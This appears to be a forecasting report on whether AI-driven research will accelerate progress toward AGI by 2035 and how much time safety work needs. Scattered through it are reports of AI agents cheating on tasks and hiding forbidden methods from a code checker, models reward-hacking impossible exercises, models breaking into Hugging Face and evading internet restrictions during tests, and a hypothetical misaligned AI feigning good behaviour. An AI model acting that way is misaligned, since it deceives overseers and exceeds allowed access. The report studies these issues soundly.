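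A feedback loop doesn't necessarily make progress accelerate. Computers have helped engineers design better computers for decades, and most technologies contribute a little to their own improvement. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) therefore ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. They call that outcome self-sustaining acceleration.

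### When the loop accelerates

A simple model has one equation:

growth rate of S = c × E^a / S^b

*S* is the quality of AI software. If *S* doubles, a developer needs half as much computing power to reach the same level of ability. *E* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent *a* describes how much extra effort speeds up progress, and it is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent *b* describes how much harder improvements become as the easy ones run out.

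If a fixed number of people do all the research, *E* stays the same while *S* rises, and progress slows. With *b* = 0.5, each doubling of *S* takes 1.4 times as long as the one before. AI companies have avoided this slowdown so far by hiring more people and buying more chips.

If AI does the research, *E* rises with *S*, because better software lets a company run more or better AI researchers on the same chips. If *E* is proportional to *S*, the growth rate is proportional to S^(a−b), so progress accelerates only if *a* exceeds *b*. The table shows one example with *a* greater than *b* and one with *a* less than *b*, both starting from an invented doubling time of six months.

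| | a = 0.7, b = 0.5 | a = 0.4, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.87 times | 1.07 times |
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 11 months |
| Ten doublings (about a thousandfold improvement) | 2.9 years | 7 years |

Ten doublings would take five years at a steady six months each. Taken literally, the equation in the first column gives infinitely good software after just under four years, but the acceleration would end as software approached the best the chips allow.

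AI progress can surge even when *a* is below *b*, because handing the research to AI may suddenly raise research effort. If effort rises tenfold at the handover and *a* is 0.4, progress immediately becomes 2.5 times as fast. It then slows by about 7% with each doubling, returning to the old pace after 13 doublings. A forecaster who asks only whether the acceleration can sustain itself could miss a surge long enough to reach AGI.

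### Which side of the line AI is on

Nobody can measure *a* and *b* directly, but while progress is steady, their ratio equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software quality and research effort have both tripled each year, which makes the ratio 1. If AI did all the research, progress would then be at the threshold between speeding up and slowing down.

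They also account for AI doing only part of the research today. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, where doubling software quality raises the score by about 4.5 points. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet that threshold, Anthropic's researchers would have to get at least 15% more done by switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8.

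The economists estimate that the actual gain is 9% per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff said it made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. The economists think the staff very likely overestimated the gain. A twofold gain would be only about 4% per point. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

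I think this conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. The threshold depends on how fast software improves, and the published estimates the economists collect range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The last two columns below apply their method to each estimate.

| Software improvement per year | What the estimate covers | Ratio of *a* to *b*, if effort triples each year | Gain needed per index point |
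|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining of small models | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining of the largest models | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | Pretraining in general | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the threshold falls below 9% and the loop would already sustain itself. But research effort is probably growing faster than threefold now, which raises the threshold again. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power used to run coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

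An average over 16 points also hides any recent change. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR reported in November that staff with access to Anthropic's best unreleased model felt about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. This doubling would pass the 15% threshold if the newer model scores less than about five points higher than Mythos 5. The figures come from informal Slack polls, so they justify measuring the effect again but don't show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

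*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), published by the research group Forethought, models a later stage, when AI can do all AI research. The model's four main inputs are how much this automation initially speeds up software progress, the ratio of *a* to *b*, how far software is from its limits, and how much is lost when many researchers work in parallel. In their Alignment Forum summary, Davidson and Houlden give about a 60% chance that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one.

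They define a year of progress as what better software and more computing power together have recently achieved in a year. Effective compute has been growing twelvefold a year, so three years of progress multiplies it by about 1,700. To match that in one year, software would have to double almost eleven times, or about once every five weeks. The acceleration in the table above is far too slow for that, so much of their result must come from a large jump in speed at the start.

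*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* expresses little confidence in its numbers, and the EA Forum version calls the model "extremely basic". The weakest input is the distance to software's limits, an estimate that comes largely from interviews about how much more efficient than the brain a computer could become. When a commenter on the LessWrong copy objected that the range was too narrow, one of the two authors agreed that the criticism was fair. A wider range would make the most dramatic outcomes more likely.

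Their scenario matters more for superintelligence than for AGI. A system that can do all AI research is already close to AGI, so the speed-up that affects when AGI arrives comes mostly earlier, while people still do part of the work.

### The part of the job that AI can't speed up

Faster coding helps a researcher only as far as the rest of the job allows. The general formula, known as Amdahl's law, is:

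overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Here *p* is the share of the job that AI speeds up and *k* is how many times faster it makes that share. If coding is half the job and AI makes it ten times faster, as in the earlier example, the whole job goes 1/0.55, or about 1.8, times faster. Even if coding took no time, the researcher would work only twice as fast. For the whole job to go ten times faster, AI has to speed up more than 90% of it.

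Anthropic has run into this limit. As Claude wrote more of the code, people couldn't review it fast enough, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human review as the company's new constraint. But AI can work on the new constraint too. In the example, if AI also made the other half of the job twice as fast, the overall speed-up would rise from 1.8 to 3.3. Something similar has happened with troubleshooting at OpenAI, where several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell this year as coding agents took over that work, and one team has stopped holding office hours.

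People also change how they work when one step becomes faster. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that AI coding agents must therefore have made each researcher more than twice as productive under any standard economic model. As an illustration (not Kwa's own), suppose a researcher's output is proportional to the square root of the code written times the square root of everything else. Eight times as much code then gives about 2.8 times the output, because researchers use the extra code for checks and experiments they would once have skipped. Kwa (2026) notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion. It also assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before AI wrote it, so the true gain is smaller if AI writes longer or worse code than people did.

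### Experiments and computing power

The most serious objection to a fast feedback loop is that AI research needs experiments, which need chips, so an AI that has a hundred times as many ideas can't test them all on the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs.

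AI could still get more out of each chip by catching bugs before an experiment starts, choosing more informative tests, stopping bad runs early and trying ideas on small models first. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power that later experiments need. The speedup depends largely on how far extra thinking can replace extra computing power, which nobody knows. One attempt to estimate this from changes in the relative cost of researchers and chips was inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff and the same chips, and then with twice the chips and the same staff. The answers would be guesses, but better than what outsiders have now.

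Small experiments can also mislead, because many improvements in algorithms have helped large models much more than small ones. In the extreme case, an AI's ability would depend on:

C = min(A, T) × T

*A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power for training. Once *A* is larger than *T*, better algorithms add nothing until the developer gets more chips. The loop would then depend on chip supply, which may grow much more slowly from 2029. Cunningham and colleagues offer a good counterargument. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because their companies were scaling up, which gave them little reason to look for other kinds. AI researchers short of chips would have a reason to look, though it is unclear whether they would find any.

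Progress may also come in spurts. If training a model involves two equally expensive processes and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by almost half and then stops falling. Some parts of the work also have little room to improve. If the low-level code that runs on the chips is already 50% efficient, AI research can at most double its speed. AI probably helps most with parts like this, where a program can check the result quickly, and least with the design of new architectures. A very fast year could therefore use up the easy gains and be followed by a slower one.

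### Better at AI research, but at what else?

The loop only requires AI to get better at AI research. It could run at full speed while AI made little progress at management, law or medicine. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that this will happen. In Reed's view, nobody can get good at solving problems without a supply of them, and the only supply is slow, expensive work in the real world. An AI confined to a data centre could rewrite its own training code without facing the problems of a hospital merger.

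His argument is a reason to doubt that automated AI research leads straight to superintelligence. It is a weaker reason to doubt AGI by 2035, because AI companies already have hundreds of millions of users and could collect a lot of real experience before then. It also assumes that AI will keep needing so much experience. Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that a narrow system, optimised only for benchmark scores, discovers an algorithm that learns from few examples and keeps learning after release. That would solve two of the problems that sceptics most often say require breakthroughs. They still think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term, which seems right because AI is much better at work that a program can check.

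### Measurements from inside Anthropic

The best evidence on the actual speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which led Lifland and colleagues to bring their dates forward. A small team spent 11 weeks studying the company's data on benchmark scores, computing power and staffing, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this. If AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, as METR tentatively estimates, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

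The confidence interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 with models from other companies included. Most of the benchmark tasks also have clear answers, and AI improves fastest on such tasks.

Anthropic redacted much more than the analysis of bottlenecks. To avoid helping competitors, it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the report and was about to sell shares to the public, aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. A report of rapid progress could help the sale. On the other hand, the result surprised METR's team, according to thezvi, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up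 of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replies that METR was free to reach its own conclusions, accepts that the redactions make them harder to check, and says the company will publish its own analysis.

Amdahl's law could explain why staff feel 12 times as productive while the company progresses only 1.9 times as fast, since a 12-fold speed-up on about half of the work makes the whole 1.9 times as fast. The staff may also be overestimating their own productivity. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey of this kind and found that it provided little evidence, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. I put much more weight on the benchmark trend than on the polls.

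Anthropic also estimates how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. In September it reported that the share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August, although it used its own models to make the ratings. According to thezvi, Benjamin Todd extended this trend and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Six months of data can't support much of a forecast, and the last quarter of the work may be far harder to hand over than the first. The share also doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. METR heard in its interviews that AI had sped up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that work done entirely by AI would soon matter more.

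### Measurements from inside OpenAI

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of their own. Each of them was also running more experiments than ever, though they had more computing power to run them on. People still had to step in at least once in over half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

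A second report followed on 18 November. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026), agents' estimated success rates on real research tasks rose a great deal between March and October:

| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI warns that part of the rise may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. The results also vary widely by type of work. Working on their own, agents handled 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

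An agent that fails at more than half of its tasks can still save a lot of time if its failures are quick to spot. When OpenAI asked 28 researchers, 27 said they would rather have its newest internal model than a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024. If most of the speed-up comes from handing over many short tasks, research could go faster without much growth in the length of the longest ones. This may help reconcile METR's report with the slow growth in reliable task length that Ramez Naam found in OpenAI's data.

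Spending on agents is a poor measure of progress. The average OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at customer prices, 62% more than in September. The published figures give no evidence that research output also rose 62% that month.

The most relevant evidence for the missing research problems is about who has the ideas. The researchers who worked on GPT-6 Astra's pretraining credited every core idea to people and said that AI had helped to implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the report, some described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One credited it with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Those who worked on the later stages of training still credited every idea they named to people. Some complained that agents lack research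 taste and produce "AI slop", while one had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

Anthropic has tested research judgement more directly, by comparing what AI and human researchers decide to do next. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude models released in 2025 made better decisions than the humans half the time, and that Claude Mythos Preview did 64% of the time in April 2026. Choosing the next step in an existing project is much easier than inventing a new way to learn, but it is part of what people mean by research taste, and AI is getting better at it.

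Academics are more cautious than the companies. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) surveys systems that revise their own training data, code or tools. Some keep useful changes, and a few get better at producing further changes in limited settings, but no study has yet shown self-improvement that reliably accelerates. This doesn't contradict METR, since most academics have neither the computing power nor the unreleased models of a large company. But it means the claim of a working loop rests on two companies' internal data.

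### What this changes by 2035

AI probably makes research at the leading companies 1.2 to 2 times as fast today, and I expect that figure to rise. Anthropic thinks the trend is unlikely to stall because it sees no flattening so far, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Forecasters were more doubtful in August 2025, when METR asked them whether the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both estimates predate this year's evidence and now look somewhat low.

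On the current-methods route, the main effect of AI research may be to cancel out a slowdown in chips. Under the chip limit described earlier, effective compute would grow only 4.5-fold a year from 2029. If AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, algorithms improve ninefold a year instead of threefold, and effective compute grows 13.5-fold, slightly faster than today. This requires only a single lasting doubling, not a self-sustaining loop. If hiring also slows, so that algorithms would otherwise improve only 1.5-fold a year, the same doubling cuts the time needed for two years of progress at today's rate from about six years to four. Both results assume that better algorithms don't depend on more chips.

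The recent four-month doubling of time horizons already includes AI's help, so speeding it up again by the full amount that METR found would count that help twice. Only a further rise in AI's help should bring the forecast date forward.

On the new-insight route, it matters a great deal which part of the work AI speeds up. Suppose that the missing idea has a median wait of ten years and that building AGI then takes three. The table shows the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 if AI doubles the speed of one stage or both from now on. (All the inputs are illustrative.)

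| What AI makes twice as fast | Chance of AGI by the end of 2035 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 34% |
| Building AGI once researchers have the idea | 41% |
| Finding the idea | 56% |
| Both | 65% |

Speeding up the search adds about three times as much as speeding up the building, because the search takes up most of the time. Yet nearly all the evidence from 2026 is about work that resembles building, such as writing code, running experiments and fixing what breaks. Some of this also helps the search, since researchers who test ideas faster learn sooner which ones work. But if the idea lies in a niche that the large companies ignore, as Byrnes expects, their thousands of agents may be working in the wrong research areas.

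## Adding the time needed to make AGI safe

Faster AI research brings AGI forward, but it may not bring safe AGI (AGI that does what people legitimately intend and causes no catastrophe) forward by as much. Researchers can do some of the safety work while they develop the system. Other work may have to wait until the system exists, or may have to be finished before anyone builds it. A simple formula covers all of these:

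date of safe AGI = max(D, P) + T

*D* is the date when developers could first build AGI, *P* is the date when the preparatory safety work is done, and *T* is the time for safety work that needs the finished system. The formula takes the later of *D* and *P*. If developers could build AGI in 2033 and the preparation ends in 2031, it costs no time. If they then need two years to test and retrain the system, safe AGI arrives in 2035. But if the preparation lasts until 2037, developers have to choose in 2033 between waiting four years and building an AGI that nobody knows how to make safe. (These dates are invented.)

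Even a small *T* matters when AGI is likely to come late. In the earlier illustration of the new-insight route, where the missing idea takes a median of ten years to find and building AGI takes another three, the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 is 34%. Adding a year of safety work afterwards lowers the chance of having safe AGI by then to 29%, and adding three years lowers it to 19%. If current methods lead to AGI in 2030, three years of safety work would still leave two years to spare.

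Leaving safety work until after AGI exists is risky as well as slow, because a system can do harm while people are still testing it. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while they were in a test environment.

Companies would rather do the safety work during development. In 2025 Anthropic described a procedure it compared to bumpers, in which researchers audit a model several times while they train it. When they see signs of misalignment, they look for the rough cause, rewind the later part of the training and try again. If the model keeps failing in the same way, they change the plan. Each rewind probably adds far less time than restarting training from scratch, but the procedure works only if the audits find the problem.

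### When the window is short

A short development window mainly limits *T*. If Byrnes is right that a new kind of AI could go from apparently irrelevant to superintelligent in two years or less, researchers would have very little time to study it once it looked relevant. In *Foom & Doom 1* he concludes that researchers need to work out alignment methods and protocols for isolated testing before the new approach looks relevant.

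Byrnes doubts that anyone could lengthen the window much. He expects training to need so few chips that tens of thousands of people or groups could do it once the method was known, and governments couldn't find them all by watching large data centres. A deliberate slowdown would require one group to keep the algorithm secret, get far ahead of everyone else and use its lead for testing. He thinks this would add months at best.

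Researchers would also learn less from tests, because a system that keeps learning might be unable to do something dangerous on the day of the test and work out how a week later. Byrnes doesn't expect the new AI to help much with its own alignment. He thinks that once it is good enough to contribute, turning it into superintelligence would take only a little more iteration, while alignment would still require people to anticipate problems nobody has seen.

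Much of this depends on Byrnes's low estimate of the computing power AGI needs. If the first AGI takes a data centre with 100,000 chips to train, only a few organisations could build it, and a government could find them and make them wait. Preparing early is also difficult because researchers have to guess what kind of system they are preparing for. Byrnes studies the brain because he expects AGI to resemble it, and some of that work may be of little use if AGI turns out to be a large language model.

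### How long safety work might take

Most published figures are estimates of how much time safety researchers might get rather than how much they need. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts the possibilities by how much political will each requires.

| Plan | Who makes time for safety | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | 10 years |
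| B | The US government | 1–3 years |
| C | The leading AI company, by spending its lead over rivals | 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company that is mostly not interested | Little beyond normal development |

Daniel Kokotajlo, whose AI Futures Project uses similar letters for its own plans, thinks a few months, as in Plan C, are probably not enough. His main reason, given in the July 2026 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, is that some failures stay hidden until it is too late. A capable AI that knows it is misaligned might behave well until it no longer has to, so developers can't just release it, watch for mistakes and fix them.

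He also expects delays to add up. There may be several changes of method between today's models and superintelligence, each with many training runs, and developers may have to stop and redo the work more than once. They are short of time even for routine tasks. Some of the coding exercises that companies train models on are impossible to solve as intended, so a model can earn a reward only by cheating. Companies remove such exercises when they find them, but this isn't the highest priority in a race.

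Safety may also require giving up efficiency. Current models reason largely in text that people can read. Kokotajlo imagines a model that passes its internal states forward directly, is five times as efficient and is much harder to monitor. A developer that refused this method would have to make up the factor of five elsewhere. That would take about eight months if effective compute keeps growing twelvefold a year, or about 13 months if it grows 4.5-fold a year. Giving up this one method could therefore use up most of the time in Plan C.

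Kokotajlo roughly estimates that making superintelligence safe will probably take more than a year, and that even a decade probably wouldn't be enough if humans did all the research. He finds it plausible that a few years would be enough with a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed. AGI that is only as good as skilled humans should be easier to make safe, because people can still check much of what it does.

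In July 2023, OpenAI started a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured up to that point. The French safety centre CeSIA describes the plan as using AI to speed up alignment research. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, ten months after the team started, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike publicly criticized the company for putting products ahead of safety.

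The July 2027 deadline has not passed, but the team that was supposed to meet it no longer exists. This is little evidence of whether four years was enough, because the team never got four years. It is better evidence of how long a company's commitment to safety work lasts when that work competes with products for staff and chips. A forecaster who allows four years for safety should therefore ask who will fund the work for that long.

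### Plan A and its pause at expert level

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) is the most detailed account of what a long slowdown might look like. It is a scenario like *AI 2027*, but the team presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without government action, but the US and China agree to prevent AI from rapidly improving itself, which delays superintelligence until 2040.

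The deal requires companies to publish their AI research and to train new models in data centres that foreign inspectors can enter. AI progress continues slowly. In the mid-2030s the countries pause development at AI that is as good as the best human experts, and much faster and cheaper. They can extend the pause indefinitely if they haven't solved alignment.

The ten-year delay therefore mostly postpones superintelligence. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August that the scenario's AI matches top professionals in basically every field by 2035, which more than meets this report's definition of AGI. Even this unusually cautious plan doesn't rule out AGI by 2035. The economy in the scenario also grows so fast that countries agree to limit growth to one doubling a year.

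The safety work in Plan A has three stages. Developers first have AIs from different companies watch one another, while other AIs try to get past the monitors to expose their weaknesses. They then change the training, and perhaps the design, until they have expert-level AIs that are honest in every situation anyone has tested. Kokotajlo thinks developers could achieve that in a couple of years with a huge investment. After that, these AIs look for methods that would also keep a superintelligence safe. A forecast of safe AGI by 2035 has to allow time for only the first two stages, so a couple of years is more relevant than a decade. But an AI that is honest in every tested situation could still fail in a new one.

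According to 80,000 Hours, the authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. Together, these estimates imply a 4–17% chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe. Any further chance of a good outcome would have to come from faster, less careful plans or from an even stricter one. Kokotajlo thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI in the present race.

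thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, collects the usual objections. Some critics think that America or China would never agree to it. Others find it much too slow or still too fast, and some think it is unnecessary because the market can handle alignment. The political objections are hard to dismiss, and the authors' low odds suggest that they largely share them.

A pause can also shorten the development window that follows. Companies could keep building data centres during the pause, so the race would go faster if it resumed. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing power makes AI research three times as fast, and that 100 times as much makes it ten times as fast. With 100 times as much, going from fully automated research to superintelligence would take about five weeks if it would have taken a year before the pause. Plan A proposes fitting new data centres with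 kill switches that both countries control, or putting American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the other side could easily seize them.

Toby Ord would prefer a moratorium on superintelligence to a pause, because a pause implies that development will resume by default. Under a moratorium, society would need a compelling reason to lift the ban. He admitted to Wiblin that many developers might crowd just below the limit, ready to race. But people might also get used to the ban and stop investing in what it forbids, which would make it easier to keep. Ord's median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI, which he calls the deadline for alignment, is 2038. That would give safety researchers about four times the most time Plan B would allow, but he can't rule out that they have less than a year.

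### Handing the work to AI

The optimistic case is that AI will do much of the safety research, quickly enough that nobody has to wait for it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide the best evidence for this so far in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They assigned a team of five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to each of ten known problems, including deception, flattery of the user and obedience to disguised harmful requests.

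Each agent reads a survey of earlier research, proposes a way to fix the problem and writes the method up before seeing any results. After another AI has checked the code for cheating, the agent trains a small open model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scores the trained model on three to five safety tests. The score for each test is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

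(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that goes from 40% to 70% has made half of the possible improvement. The agents try to raise the geometric mean of these shares across the tests. This mean is zero if any test shows no improvement, so they can't succeed by fixing only one symptom. They share their results and try again for up to 48 hours. The program rejects any method that makes the model significantly worse at general knowledge, maths or following instructions.

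For all ten problems, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas, which covered seven of the problems. On those seven, the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea. The agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150.

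That comparison favors the agents. The researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and couldn't improve it after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts and partly reflects luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results, which is more relevant to the time needed because agents may not have to wait for human ideas on problems like these.

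In a separate trial, a weaker model helped align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of Anthropic's safety training. The improved version scored 65% on an audit of the same ten problems, compared with 72% for the released version. Safety research might keep up with AI progress if each generation could do this for the next. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and nobody tested whether the improvement would survive a lot of further training on other tasks.

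The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Mostly they reran the same model to get a higher score by chance. A few tried to hide a forbidden method from the AI that checked their code. None of the methods the study reports came from these attempts, but the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, give the main reply to the optimists in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They argue that the plan could fail even if the AIs doing the research have no hidden aims. Before releasing a new model, someone has to estimate how likely it is to be safe. That estimate depends on judgements that people are bad at, such as whether a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well in the world. AI that learns from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that people don't notice.

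Combining the evidence is just as hard. Suppose a misaligned model has a 30% chance of passing each of ten tests. If the tests are independent, its chance of passing them all is about six in a million. But suppose there is a 5% chance that all ten share a flaw that lets the model through. Then its chance of passing them all is at least 5%. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-generated research to share more flaws than human research does, because the AI researchers may all be copies of one model. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but here they might be discovered only after a company had released a dangerous system.

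The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Chen and colleagues chose problems that existing tests can measure, and say their results may not carry over to research that is hard to check. They also expect safety to improve more slowly than ability once failures appear only over days of work. Their agents could try about 150 methods because each took half an hour to train. If each attempt needed a three-day trial, five agents working in parallel would take three months to try that many.

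Automation will probably greatly shorten the measurable part of safety work, but it will shorten the rest much less. Suppose, for illustration, that half of a four-year programme is measurable and AI makes that half ten times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the programme still takes 2.2 years. To fit the work into months, AI would also have to speed up the judgements that Bowkis and colleagues worry about, and people would need a reason to trust those judgements.

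### What the pauses of 2026 delayed

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause on training and tool use for its most capable models. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given in internal tests.

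OpenAI's two pauses seem to have had little effect on dates. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after it restarted the large run. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 in October and released GPT-6.2 on 18 November, so the public got a successor about three to seven weeks late. The September pause had presumably ended by then. Even if every day of the pauses had delayed AGI by a day, the total delay would be about ten weeks at most. METR's November measurements show no slowdown, and forecasters shifted to earlier dates that month.

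Ten weeks is near the bottom of the range for Plan C. The companies also seem to have spent the time mainly on containing their models, which is necessary but doesn't make the models better aligned.

Calls to slow AI development have been more ambitious than the actual pauses. More than a thousand people at AI companies signed a letter saying governments should be able to slow AI development and coordinate this internationally, and Kokotajlo told Lawfare that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it. In September, Dario Amodei called on the industry to coordinate its pace, and Sam Altman agreed. But the only step both companies committed to was letting outside evaluators work inside them, which would not necessarily delay development. President Trump said that month the US would not be "putting on brakes".

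Kokotajlo had raised his odds for Plan A from 15% to 18% by August, according to his interviewer at Lawfare, and had cut his odds that nobody slows down at all from 30% to 20%. It therefore seems reasonable for a 2035 forecast to allow for a delay of some months and to give a much smaller probability to a delay of several years.

A company that can delay for only a few months also has to decide when to do so. A *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* suggests saving most of that time until AI is about to take over the research, even though this raises the risk of losing control earlier. On that view, the short pauses of 2026 came too early to be the most important ones.

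### Trading speed for safety

A slowdown makes AGI by 2035 less likely, but it can leave *safe* AGI by 2035 just as likely. Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by then and, if it arrives, a 50% chance of being safe. Safe and unsafe AGI then each have a 30% chance. Now suppose a slowdown cuts the chance of AGI to 45%, but the extra time raises the chance that it is safe to 70%. The chance of safe AGI is then 31.5%, about the same as before, while the chance of unsafe AGI falls to 13.5%.

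The table adds two forecasters with different views of how hard safety is. All the figures are invented.

| View of safety | Slowdown? | AGI by 2035 | Share that is safe | Safe AGI | Unsafe AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middling | No | 60% | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Middling | Yes | 45% | 70% | 31% | 14% |
| Optimistic | No | 60% | 90% | 54% | 6% |
| Optimistic | Yes | 45% | 95% | 43% | 2% |
| Pessimistic | No | 60% | 20% | 12% | 48% |
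| Pessimistic | Yes | 45% | 40% | 18% | 27% |

The slowdown lowers the optimist's estimate of the chance of safe AGI by 2035 and raises the pessimist's. Because it cuts the chance of AGI by 2035 by a quarter, it can't raise the chance of safe AGI by then for anyone who already thinks AGI built by that date would be more than 75% likely to be safe. Such a person could still favour slowing down, because it also reduces the chance of unsafe AGI, and most of the 15 percentage points it takes off the chance of AGI by 2035 reflect AGI arriving later.

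These figures assume that every leading developer slows down and spends the extra time on safety. If one company stops and its closest rival doesn't, the chance of AGI by 2035 stays near 60%, and how much of that is the chance of safe AGI depends mostly on the rival.

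## Combining the estimates into a probability for 2035

To get a single probability of AGI by 2035, a forecaster can combine estimates of how long the missing idea will take to find, how long development will take after that, and how far today's methods will go. The inputs in this section are illustrative unless they are attributed to a named person. Readers can replace any they disagree with and see how much the result changes.

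### The new-insight route

On this route, AGI arrives by the end of 2035 only if researchers find the missing idea early enough to leave time for building. With nine years left, a median wait of *m* years and a window of *w* years, the chance is:

P = 1 − 2^(−(9 − w)/m)

| Median wait for the idea | One-year window | Three-year window | Five-year window | Eight-year window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
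| 5 years | 67% | 56% | 43% | 13% |
| 10 years | 43% | 34% | 24% | 7% |
| 20 years | 24% | 19% | 13% | 3% |

With a ten-year wait for the idea, a one-year development window gives a 43% chance of AGI by 2035, and a five-year window gives 24%. Halving the wait to five years while keeping the five-year window also gives 43%. The timing of the idea therefore matters as much as the time needed to build AGI, and a forecaster who argues carefully for a one-year window but assumes "about a decade" for the idea has justified only one of the two estimates.

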